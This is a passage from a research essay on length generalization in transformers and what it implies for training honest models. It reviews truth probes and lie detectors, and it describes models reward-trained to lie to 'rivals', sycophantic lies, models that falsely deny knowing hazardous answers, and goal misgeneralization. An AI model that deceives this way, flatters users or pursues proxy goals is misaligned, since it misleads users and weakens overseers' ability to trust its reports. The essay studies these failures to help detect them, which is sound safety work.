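Each line depends only on two digits and the carry from the line before. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, but a line can contain only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different calculations. A thousand-digit sum uses the same 200, so a network that has learned them all has no new arithmetic to learn. It still has to find the right two digits each time and avoid mistakes. If it gets each line right 99.9% of the time, it gets all thousand lines right only 37% of the time.

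The repair for parity works the same way. Zhou and colleagues put an index hint before each bit and had the network write the hint for every 1, followed by the parity so far. All their networks trained on inputs of up to 40 bits then had perfect accuracy on 50-bit inputs.

The index hints probably mattered a lot. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to write the running parity without such hints, and the models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. Even the first few steps went wrong on these strings, which suggests that the models were reading the wrong bits. Padding the text so that each bit stayed at the same distance from its step helped only partly.

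The same researchers had more success without further training. They showed a language model with 128 billion weights a few worked examples about a coin that some people flip and others leave alone. Whether the coin ends up heads is a parity question. From examples with only a few flips, the model could extend the pattern to as many as 20 flips, with accuracy well above chance. The examples supplied the format of the steps, but the ability to extend the pattern came from pretraining. Larger models did better at this, but size did not help when Anil and colleagues fine-tuned on parity directly.

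Theoretical work also supports using written steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning parity when the examples include intermediate steps, and a much weaker one when they don't. The steps may be needed only during training. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) first trains a transformer on the partial results of parity calculations, then blanks them out in stages until the network answers in a single pass. Someone still has to supply the partial results at the start.

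*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) proposes one format for every algorithm. The network writes out the state of a very simple computer after each step, so each new line is mostly a copy of the last one. The designer still has to know which algorithm to write in this format.

Steps that seem natural to a person can also make a task harder. When Zhou and colleagues added written steps to the task of finding the most common symbol, accuracy on longer inputs fell, even on the final answer alone. The steps required a longer RASP-L program than the task itself.

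### Loops and sharper attention

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, while an ordinary transformer runs each layer once. McLeish and colleagues added loops to their network and fed the original input back in on every pass. Combined with their position encoding, these changes raised accuracy on sums longer than those in training from 92.9% to 99.1%.

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) uses loops for copying, parity and addition. It trains only on final answers, so the designer doesn't have to write out the steps. But the number of rounds depends on the problem, and the designer needs to know how that number grows with the input. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) studies networks that learn when to stop, which could remove some of this requirement.

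Another repair deals with attention, which gives each symbol a share proportional to e^score. Every other symbol in the input therefore takes some attention away from a good match. Suppose the right symbol scores 5 and all the others score 0. Among 10 symbols, it gets 94% of the attention, but among 1,000 it gets only 13%.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) counters this by making the scores grow with the logarithm of the input length. If the right symbol scores 2 log *n* instead of 5, its share is 92% among 10 symbols and 99.9% among 1,000. Networks that use this scaling throughout training generalize better to longer inputs, and adding it to an already trained network helps somewhat. *TabICLv2* (2026), which applies attention to data in tables, cites a theoretical result that scaling with log *n* is necessary to keep attention sharp.

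This repair contains no arithmetic, but it may still depend partly on the task. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, note that earlier proposals for the right scaling range from the square root of log *n* to the square of log *n*. They prove that the right scaling depends on how many competitors score almost as high as the best match. In sorting, for example, longer lists contain more numbers that are close together.

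### Reading the digits with a tool

Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, gave networks an external memory tool. Their main network, Mamba, is a state space model, which reads its input in order and keeps a memory of fixed size, so it can't hold an arbitrarily long number. With the tool, it can move a pointer to a digit, read it, write part of the answer and move on.

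After training on sums of up to 5 digits, Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers trained the same way did not extrapolate to longer sums. Mamba also learned to multiply numbers of up to 10 digits by a one- or two-digit number, and it made no errors when the longer number had 1,000 digits. The tool helped less on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where Mamba trained on up to 8 disks and solved only 49% of puzzles with 12.

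The researchers wrote a program that generated every thought, pointer movement and output in the training examples for the arithmetic tasks. They also proved that a model with fixed memory can learn any computable task of this kind at every length, if it can use the tool repeatedly and has suitable training examples. In the proof, they construct those examples from an algorithm that already solves the task.

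### Teaching parity one step at a time

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of how much supplied knowledge matters. The researchers wrote three correct programs for parity in ALTA, a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights.

The first two programs pass the running parity along the string, one position per layer. In the string 101, the first position starts with parity 1. The second position copies this parity and keeps it, because its own bit is 0. The third position copies it and flips it to 0, because its own bit is 1. One program finds the previous position by looking one place to the left, and the other looks it up by its number. The third program counts all the ones and then checks whether the count is odd.

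All three compiled programs were correct on every test. Shaw and colleagues then tried to teach the programs to networks. They ran each program on strings of up to 20 bits, recorded the state before and after every step, and trained the small network within each layer to reproduce these steps. The compiler set the other weights. For comparison, they trained ordinary transformers on the final answers alone. Every network was perfect on strings of up to 20 bits, but their accuracy differed on longer ones.

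| What the network learned from | Accuracy on more than 20 bits | Accuracy on more than 20 ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps of the program that looks one place left | 100% | 100% |
| Steps of the program that uses numbered positions | 52% | 51% |
| Steps of the program that counts the ones | 78% | 50% |
| Final answers only, eight designs | 49–65% | 48–52% |

So a correct program was not enough, even when training covered every step. The program with numbered positions needs an instruction for position 21, which never occurred in training. The counting program has to classify 21 as odd or even, and no training string had 21 ones. Only the first program uses the same few steps at every length.

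The ordinary transformers behaved most like the counting program. Those with relative position encodings could sometimes handle longer strings, but only when the number of ones was familiar. Soon after the number of ones passed 20, they gave the same answer to every string. Some of these networks had 40 layers that shared their weights, so they could in principle have learned to pass the parity along for strings of up to 40 bits. Training did not find that method, so a loop alone was not enough.

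The program that looks one place left also needs fewer rules than the counting program: 7 rather than 31, at least in its minimal form for these training strings. But it needs many more layers, and Shaw and colleagues suggest that the networks prefer methods that need few layers. Judging simplicity by the number of rules would have led to the wrong prediction that the networks would learn the program that looks left.

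The same gap appears on SCAN. A handwritten program solves every command, using up to 512 layers. Networks trained in the ordinary way, with between 2 and 256 encoder layers and the same number of decoder layers, reached at most 13% accuracy on the hardest tests, and adding layers did not help.

### A million bits from 99 weights

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) reports the longest additions of all. Wei's network applies the same rule at every position, using only a small neighbourhood around it. After each pass, the network rounds the result at every position to a definite symbol, so small errors can't build up. It repeats the whole process until nothing changes.

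The network, which had 99 weights and was trained on 16-bit numbers, added binary numbers of up to a million bits with 100% accuracy. It needed 22 rounds for a random million-bit sum and 1,000,001 for a sum in which the carry ran through every position.

These numbers are less surprising than they look, because adding two bits and an incoming carry involves only eight cases. Once a network gets all eight right, repeating them a million times tests whether errors build up, not whether the network can discover how to add. Wei also trained the network on the correct result of each step, not just on finished sums. He says the training speed depends on having these results, and he leaves the discovery of unknown rules to future work.

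The evidence for the longest inputs is also thin in places. The million-bit parity test used a single string, and the paper doesn't say how many random sums it tested for addition. The paper also wrongly claims that earlier repairs stop at two or three times the training length. Cho and colleagues reached more than six times that length, and Malach and colleagues reached 200 times.

### Learning without a script

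Some repairs require knowing much less about the method. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) let a standard transformer generate its own training data. They first trained it on correct sums of up to 16 digits, with the digits of every number in reverse order. The network then answered 50,000 17-digit sums, and they trained it on those answers before moving on to 18 digits. By repeating this process, it reached nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums. On copying, it went from strings of 10 digits to more than 120.

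This works because a network that has learned to solve problems of one length can often solve problems of the next length. The designers supplied the order of difficulty and, for addition, the reversed format. On harder tasks such as multiplication, errors accumulated unless Lee and colleagues filtered the answers, for example by keeping those that won a majority vote.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a simple one-layer transformer that gets a reward only for a correct final answer. Its task is to follow a path through a graph, a set of points joined by links. They prove that the transformer learns to write down the path one point at a time, although no one shows it this method, and that the method extends to longer paths. But learning becomes infeasible unless the training data include enough easy problems that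 need only a few steps.

Malach and colleagues also tried a task for which they didn't write out the method. They recorded an existing AI agent as it fixed bugs in small programs, then trained other models to imitate it. Mamba trained on programs of up to 16 files and kept much of its accuracy on larger ones. But the researchers told the agent what the bug was and how to fix it, and they kept only the successful attempts, so they still had to recognize a correct solution.

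### What the designers supplied

| Repair | Task | Gain | Knowledge supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index hints and reversed digits (Zhou and colleagues) | Addition | From just over 40 digits to 50, with the longest carries | Which digits match, and which way carries run |
| Shared position numbers (Cho and colleagues) | Addition | From 30 digits to 200 | Which digits match, and which way carries run |
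| Numbering the digits in each number (McLeish and colleagues) | Addition | From 20 digits to 100 | Which digits match, and which way carries run |
| Written steps with index hints (Zhou and colleagues) | Parity | From 40 bits to 50 | What to write after each 1 |
| A few worked examples (Anil and colleagues) | Coin flips | From a few flips to 20, with some errors | The format of the steps |
| Loops, on top of digit numbering (McLeish and colleagues) | Addition | From 92.9% to 99.1% on longer sums | That the method repeats |
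| Attention scaled to length (*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*) | Long inputs in general | Better accuracy on longer inputs | Possibly how many close competitors there are |
| Memory tool (Malach and colleagues) | Addition | From 5 digits to 1,000 | Every step |
| Training on program steps (Shaw and colleagues) | Parity | From 20 bits to 40 | Every step, and all the weights outside the small network in each layer |
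| Local rule, repeated (Wei) | Binary addition | From 16 bits to 1,000,000 | Every step, and that the rule is local |
| Training on its own answers (Lee and colleagues) | Copying | From 10 digits to over 120 | An order of difficulty |
| Reward for final answers (Ran-Milo and colleagues) | Following a path | A proof that the method extends to longer paths | Correct answers, and enough easy problems |

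The gains are not directly comparable because the tests stopped at different lengths and used different networks. Still, the longest extrapolations came from the repairs that supplied every step.

### Could anyone write out the steps of honesty?

None of these researchers discusses honesty, but their results affect how far the comparison with parity holds. If every repair depends on knowing the rule, developers have no equivalent repair for honesty. They can't write out the steps that turn a network's model of the world into an honest sentence, because they don't know how the network represents the world. Index hints for honesty would have to mark which parts of the network's internal state correspond to which human concepts, and Christiano feared that this translation would be hard to learn.

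The experiments with ALTA, Wei's network and the memory tool on arithmetic support this pessimistic view most directly, because the training data in each case gave the right result for every step. ALTA also had three correct programs, and networks trained on the steps of two of them still failed on longer strings. Even a correct account of honest reporting, then, might not carry over to new questions.

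Position coupling and index hints are weaker support because they supply a useful fact about addition and leave the network to learn the rest. Developers know some facts like this about honesty too. For example, an honest reporter can reuse what the predictor has already computed, so Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing computing time. But their counterexamples show that a human simulator might also do well under this penalty, whereas matching the digits helps with addition without favouring any obvious proxy.

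The optimistic view is that parity and long sums are hard mainly because a transformer has no loop within a single pass, and that general methods can make up for this. The best example is written reasoning, which the frontier models in Mohsenvand's tests could use, and they got most of the 300-digit sums right. Rewards for final answers, training on a network's own answers, and attention scaling also support this view. Loops support it only in part, since ALTA's looped networks still learned to count. If general methods are enough, we can infer less about honesty from the failures on small tasks, because honesty may not require a long computation.

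These methods may be less general than they seem, for two reasons. Human text contains many worked sums, so the frontier models probably had the rule in their training data. Most of the general repairs also need correct answers, or at least a network that is usually right on slightly harder problems.

Honesty differs most on that second requirement. The easy problems in Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof would correspond to questions that people can check. But on those questions, the honest answer is the same as the answer a person would be predicted to give, so rewarding correct answers doesn't favour honesty over predicting people's answers. Written reasoning doesn't solve this, because although it helps a network carry out a long computation, the network could use it to work out what a judge will believe. Developers could look for such reasoning, though penalizing it has risks that a later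 section describes.

Training a network on its own answers could even reinforce a proxy. Suppose a network has learned "one or three ones" from strings of up to four bits. It then labels all 32 strings of five bits and gets only 11111 wrong. When the network trains on these labels, the only string that could have corrected it supports the proxy instead. A majority vote among several networks would not help if most of them had learned the same proxy.

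Researchers also used correct answers to decide which networks to keep. Anil and colleagues found that networks with the same design, training data and training error could perform very differently on longer strings, depending on settings such as the learning rate. Cho and colleagues selected the best version from each training run by its error on 200-digit sums. Selecting networks this way is reasonable for testing what a method can achieve, but developers can't use it to select for honesty on questions that nobody can answer.

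So the general repairs weaken the argument that honesty will be hard to learn because parity is hard to learn, but they do little to solve the problem of ambiguous feedback. A method learned on tasks with known steps might carry over to tasks whose steps are unknown. Shaw and colleagues raise this possibility for networks trained on the steps of known programs, but they have not tested it.

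## Whether language models represent truth in a simple form

Christiano worried that an honest network would need a complicated translation from its own concepts into human ones. Researchers can test this on existing language models by checking whether a weighted sum of a model's activations separates true statements from false ones. If it does, the translation is simple for those statements, because the model has already done the difficult computation.

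A good readout would not make the model honest, though. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- Truth can be read from the model's activations.
- The model uses this information when it chooses an answer.
- The model is honest, meaning that it says what it believes.

The evidence is strongest for readability and much weaker for the other two.

### A direction in the activations

At any layer, a model's activations for a word are a list of several thousand numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A linear probe's weights define a direction in this space, and its score is how far the point lies along that direction. A model has a truth direction if true statements consistently lie further along some direction than false ones.

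*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes a method that searches, without using labels, for a direction in a model's activations that represents truth. The method turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. Only one can be true, so the method looks for a direction that separates the two statements in each pair.

Early probes often failed on sentences containing "not". A probe that has learned only that "Paris" goes with "France" labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied this problem with short, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger models they tested, probes fitted only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words.

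These topics share almost no vocabulary, so the probes had probably found something more general than word patterns. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) confirmed this with a classifier that used only the wording. It got 49% of the Spanish statements right, while the published probes got 97%. But probes fitted on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements, getting 7% right in the smaller of the two models and 55% in the larger. The wording classifier got 0%, presumably because a big first number makes a "larger than" statement likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement likely to be false. The smaller model's probe seems to have relied on much the same cue.

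Training on text could produce a truth direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A network that can tell whether a passage has been reliable so far can better predict the rest. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer transformer in which this happens. The network first memorized individual facts and only much later developed a direction that separates true from false.

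This evidence favours the view that networks represent human concepts in a simple form. But Marks and Tegmark point out that the statements they tested were too uncontroversial to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". This limitation is important because the same distinction separates a direct translator from a human simulator.

### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested how general truth directions are, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They collected statements of five kinds:

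| Kind of truth | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information", as an example of ethical behaviour |

A probe fitted on any one of these kinds worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies (the cases from the first section in which a model adopts the user's answer). When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the kinds of truth and lies together, it worked well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has no general representation of truth.

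Ying and colleagues propose that a model's activations contain directions of every degree of generality. Some predict truth everywhere, some only in a few areas and some in just one. A probe fitted on a single area can use any mixture of the directions that work there, so it fails in areas where the narrower ones no longer predict truth. To check this, they removed the general directions from the activations and fitted new probes, which still worked in their own area but dropped towards chance elsewhere.

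The joint probe's success supports the optimistic view, since one weighted sum was enough for very different kinds of truth. The researchers had to include labelled sycophantic lies, which supports the view that ambiguous data is the obstacle.

Probes fitted on other kinds of truth also did worse on sycophantic lies after later training. They scored 0.74 in the version of Llama-70B trained only to predict text and 0.62 in the chat version. In the chat version of a model with 8 billion weights, they scored 0.59. Developers usually train chat models on human feedback, which might explain the drop, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one part of the training.

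### Limits of the simple readout

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* suggests that simple readouts, called probes, work mainly for facts a model can recall. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave small models statements that took more and more steps to check. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes could tell almost perfectly from the early layers on whether statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were true. Even a probe fitted on the task scored only 0.82 on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes also did worse on arithmetic with two or three operations than with one.

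The results also depended on the layer. Probes fitted on plain statements about cities ranked the negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but worked on both kinds in the middle layers. So a probe that fails at one layer may succeed at another, where the model has finished computing whether the statement is true.

These results somewhat support the view that honesty requires extra complexity, because the readout is not equally simple for every question. But Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' answers. A model with 8 billion weights may not have computed whether the harder statements were true, in which case there was no judgement to read out.

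*Correctness Is a Direction* found a similar lack of generality between tests. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations between right and wrong answers over 50 questions. On science questions, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy was 44% when they chose the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, and 67% when they chose the answer furthest along this direction. A direction computed for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, raised five models' accuracy on that test from 29–40% to 72–81%.

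The direction from the science questions did not work on TruthfulQA. In two of three small models, the directions for different tests were nearly at right angles, which suggests a separate translation for each kind of question, though angles can mislead. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary angles between probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, while a measure that ignores dimensions in which the activations hardly vary explained 98%. Their joint probe also shows that separate directions don't rule out a general one.

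### Allies and rivals

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that separates the truth from the answer a model is supposed to give. The prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, which stand for 0 and 1 in a code that changes on every trial.

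In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing this way:

| | True answer | False answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To an ally | +1 | −1 |
| To a rival | −2 | +1.5 |

After training, the model gave rivals a false answer on every test trial. Jayabahu then fitted a linear probe on ally trials alone to read the true bit from the model's final layer. On rival trials, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

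The fitting data can explain the score of 0.006, so the score need not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to predict one is identical to a probe fitted to predict the other. On rival trials they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. The probe that scored 0.006 for the true bit therefore scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

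The game has four possible cases:

| Prescribed answer | Role (ally = 0, rival = 1) | True bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The true bit is 1 when exactly one of the other two values is 1. This relation is exclusive-or, which is parity on two bits.

No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the role can reproduce the true bit. With weights *a* and *b*, the two cases where the true bit is 1 score *a* and *b*, and the two where it is 0 score 0 and *a* + *b*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b*, so the first two cases cannot both score higher than the other two. The second probe's perfect score therefore shows that the activations contain something beyond the prescribed answer and the role, such as a copy of the true bit.

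The link to parity doesn't support the idea that honesty is hard for a network. Parity gets hard as the string gets longer, and this string has only two bits. The prompt also gives the model the truth, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the prescribed answer and the role. It has to combine the truth with the role to find the prescribed answer, and that calculation is also an exclusive-or. So in this game, the strategy of lying to rivals requires computing a parity, while always telling the truth does not.

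The study supports the view that ambiguous data is the main obstacle. The probe is a very simple learner, and it learned the wrong rule because its data fitted two rules. But ambiguous data did not always lead to the wrong rule. In the models that reversed the final-layer readout, probes fitted on ally trials still read the truth perfectly at some earlier layers. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes fitted only on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. This matches the impossibility theorem, under which ambiguous feedback permits the wrong rule but does not guarantee it.

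A probe that scores well on ally trials can still fail on rival trials. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a new ally-only probe for each. For one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 on rival trials, while an old probe fitted under a different instruction scored 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

### How far the game generalizes

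The most important limitation is that the prompt stated the bit, so the successful probe may have read a leftover copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believed or worked out. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to infer the bit from a comparison, such as whether one queue held fewer items than another. In Gemma, the probe fitted on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This suggests that the model computed the answer.

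But no model in this version lied reliably. The Gemma model, which was instructed to deceive and had no reward training, lied on only about 55% of rival trials. Three attempts to teach the behaviour with rewards failed. So Jayabahu has not shown that the truth can still be read from a model that lies consistently and has to work out the truth for itself.

The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 is also not perfectly controlled, because the successful probe had about twice as many examples and Jayabahu did not test the two probes with equal numbers. The larger obstacle in practice is that the successful probe needed correctly labeled rival trials, and developers who have not yet caught a model lying may have none.

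### Other rules that look like truth

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same problem in eight existing probes for truth, lies and deception. The researchers had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant.

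At first, the truthful answers followed an ordinary prompt and the false ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character prompt, several probes did worse than chance. The researchers also built a test in which following an instruction conflicts with answering truthfully. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

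The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The last one is new.

| Data used to fit the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Instruction conflicts with truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same situation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
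| True and false facts, plus questions where the instruction demands the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe is still a weighted sum, and its data covers only city locations, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Adding cases where truth and obedience conflict was enough to make it work on characters that were not in its training data. This is evidence that truth is not hard to represent, at least for simple facts, and that the data has to include cases where the candidate rules lead to different answers.

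Its perfect score on the last test is less impressive than it looks, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the data to remove that confusion. They expect other confusions to remain. On another model, one older probe scored almost perfectly on all their tests for specific confusions but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

The new data does not separate what is true from what people would call true, because every label in this study comes from a fact that people know. Well-known misconceptions could help to separate the two, though not on questions that nobody can answer.

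### Directions for honest and deceptive characters

If language models work by simulating characters, a direction that separates honest characters from deceptive ones might generalize better than one fitted on particular lies. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had two small Llama models play roles such as spin doctor and fact checker, and averaged the activations for each role. The main axis of variation among these averages cleanly separated the honest roles from the deceptive ones. Probes limited to the top three axes usually transferred better between datasets than probes that used the full activations.

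This supports the idea that training on text gives a network a compact concept of an honest speaker. But in *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found that such directions can depend heavily on wording. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on cases where a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A direction built from roles that deny or admit knowledge flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

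Al Zami and colleagues then compared only replies with the exact words "I do not know the answer." Their three main role-based directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721 on these replies, but random directions scored as high as 0.733, so the roles had added nothing measurable.

A direction for knowledge did better. The researchers wrote the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, then took the average difference in activations between the two groups as the direction. It scored 0.793 on the identically worded replies. It also beat the random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. Even where it succeeded, the direction might partly reflect the topic, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions.

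### Reading truth and using it

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers add it to the model's activations and check whether the output changes, a method called steering. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether false statements about Spanish words were true. Adding a truth direction made the smaller of their two main models label many of them "TRUE". The best direction had 85% of the effect of replacing the false statement with a true one. So a model can use something close to this direction, at least when its task is to judge statements.

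That direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, classified statements roughly as well but had only 33% of the effect.

A toy example shows how a better probe can be a worse tool for steering. Suppose a network has just two activations. The first is truth plus topic, and the second is topic alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the topic and leaves only truth. But truth affects only the first activation, so steering along the probe's direction would also change the second and disturb the network's information about the topic.

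Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for reading and changing concepts in three current small models. The directions ranged from one designed to separate the classes to the plain difference between the class averages, and they adjusted the strength of each so that all disturbed unrelated text equally. The best direction for reading truthfulness was never the best for changing it. The same was true of sentiment, and the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

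Steering along a general truth direction can make answers slightly worse. Ying and colleagues tried it on 1,024 factual questions with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Steering along directions specific to one area raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. This weakens the case that the model relies on the general direction when it answers, though the effects are small and the general direction also contains information about sycophancy, which does not help with factual questions.

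In the ally and rival game, the gap was larger. One direction predicted the true bit perfectly, but adding it to the reward-trained Gemma model produced truthful answers on at most 2 of 1,000 rival trials. Adding a larger amount had more effect on a Qwen model. But the addition was the same on every trial, so it may only have made one answer more likely, without making the model use the truth.

These experiments don't favour any of the three views about how networks learn honesty. But they weaken the inference that if the concept is already in the network, training only has to select it. A concept that researchers can read easily may have little influence on what the model says.

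### Knowing and saying

Even without a motive to deceive, a model can fail to report information that its activations contain. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion weights that answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials when asked whether statements were valid. Half were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its activations scored 0.964 and did well even when the valid and invalid statements contained the same words in a different order.

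Role-play can also change what a model says without much changing what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored the model's representation of claims on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training raised the score by only 0.05 for false claims the figure would have believed, although the model stayed in character almost perfectly. When challenged, it defended such claims only 14% of the time.

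Training had a deeper effect when it caused emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. This training raised the score of some false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims tested. So training can change a model's representation of truth as well as its answers, and a probe that works before training may not work afterwards. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track not belief itself but something related to it, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

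The least encouraging result comes from the most direct test of lie detection, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which studied 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe and used their written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Probes that detected lies in models instructed to lie did much worse on these models. Only an AI judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. Part of its advantage came from the choice of test cases, because the verification favoured beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

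Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. The probes may have learned to recognize an instruction to lie, which would be another case of ambiguous data. Or training may have made the truth harder to read, which would support the view that honesty can be hard to represent. Fitting a probe on some of the trained liars and testing it on the rest would help distinguish these explanations.

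## Which rule trained systems take up when several fit

Probes can use the internal activations of many language models to distinguish true statements from false ones, at least for simple facts, so the concept of truth is often available for training to select. But proxies may be available too, and training may select one because it is simpler for the network, because it gets more reward, or because nothing in the training data counts against it. New examples can supply missing evidence against a proxy, but they won't help if the feedback itself favours it.

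### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

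Shah and colleagues described more cases the same year. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner anyway and lost reward.

The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, rather than to the coin, mainly because nothing in training contradicted that rule. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin away from the end in 2% of the training levels, the agent learned to go to the coin. It could evidently learn the intended goal, and a small share of counterexamples was enough to overcome any preference for running to the end.

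### How rare the counterexamples can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes experiments with a simulated mouse trained in small mazes. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels, on which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, to test how low it could fall before the mouse pursued the proxy instead of the intended goal.

| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
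| --- | --- | --- |
| Find cheese, usually in the top left corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Find cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Collect keys to open chests | Collect keys, even more than the chests require | About 10% |

When fewer levels distinguished the goal from the proxy, the mouse did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy on the others. It lost little reward this way, because a mouse that fails on 1% of levels loses at most 1% of the available reward.

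The threshold also depends on the task, which suggests that inductive bias plays a part. Going to a corner may be much simpler to learn than finding cheese, because a corner never moves. Going to a dish would have less of an advantage as a proxy, because the mouse has to find the dish too.

The researchers then tried to make training concentrate on the levels where the mouse did worst compared with what was possible:

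1. The program generates new levels and lets the current mouse play them.
2. It estimates the mouse's regret on each level, which is the best possible score minus the mouse's average score.
3. It stores the levels with the highest regret and trains the mouse on those.
4. In a more advanced version, it also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed levels if their regret is high.

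A mouse that always heads for the corner has high regret on exactly those levels where the cheese is somewhere else. Those levels fill the store, so they become common in training even if the generator rarely produces them and nobody knows in advance what the proxy is.

When 1% of levels were distinguishing, every version of this method prevented the corner proxy, while ordinary training did not. The best version edited levels and used a program that calculated the highest possible score. This version worked on all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When no levels were distinguishing initially, the method could succeed only if its random edits could create some that were.

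Developers usually can't calculate the highest possible score, so the more practical versions used the highest score the mouse had ever achieved on a level. This failed on the task with keys and chests, where the editing method with estimated scores did worse than ordinary training. If the mouse has never done well on a level, its usual poor score looks like the best possible, so its estimated regret is low.

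Honesty would be harder still, because its distinguishing cases include questions on which the evaluator, and therefore the reward, is wrong.

### When the data fits both rules

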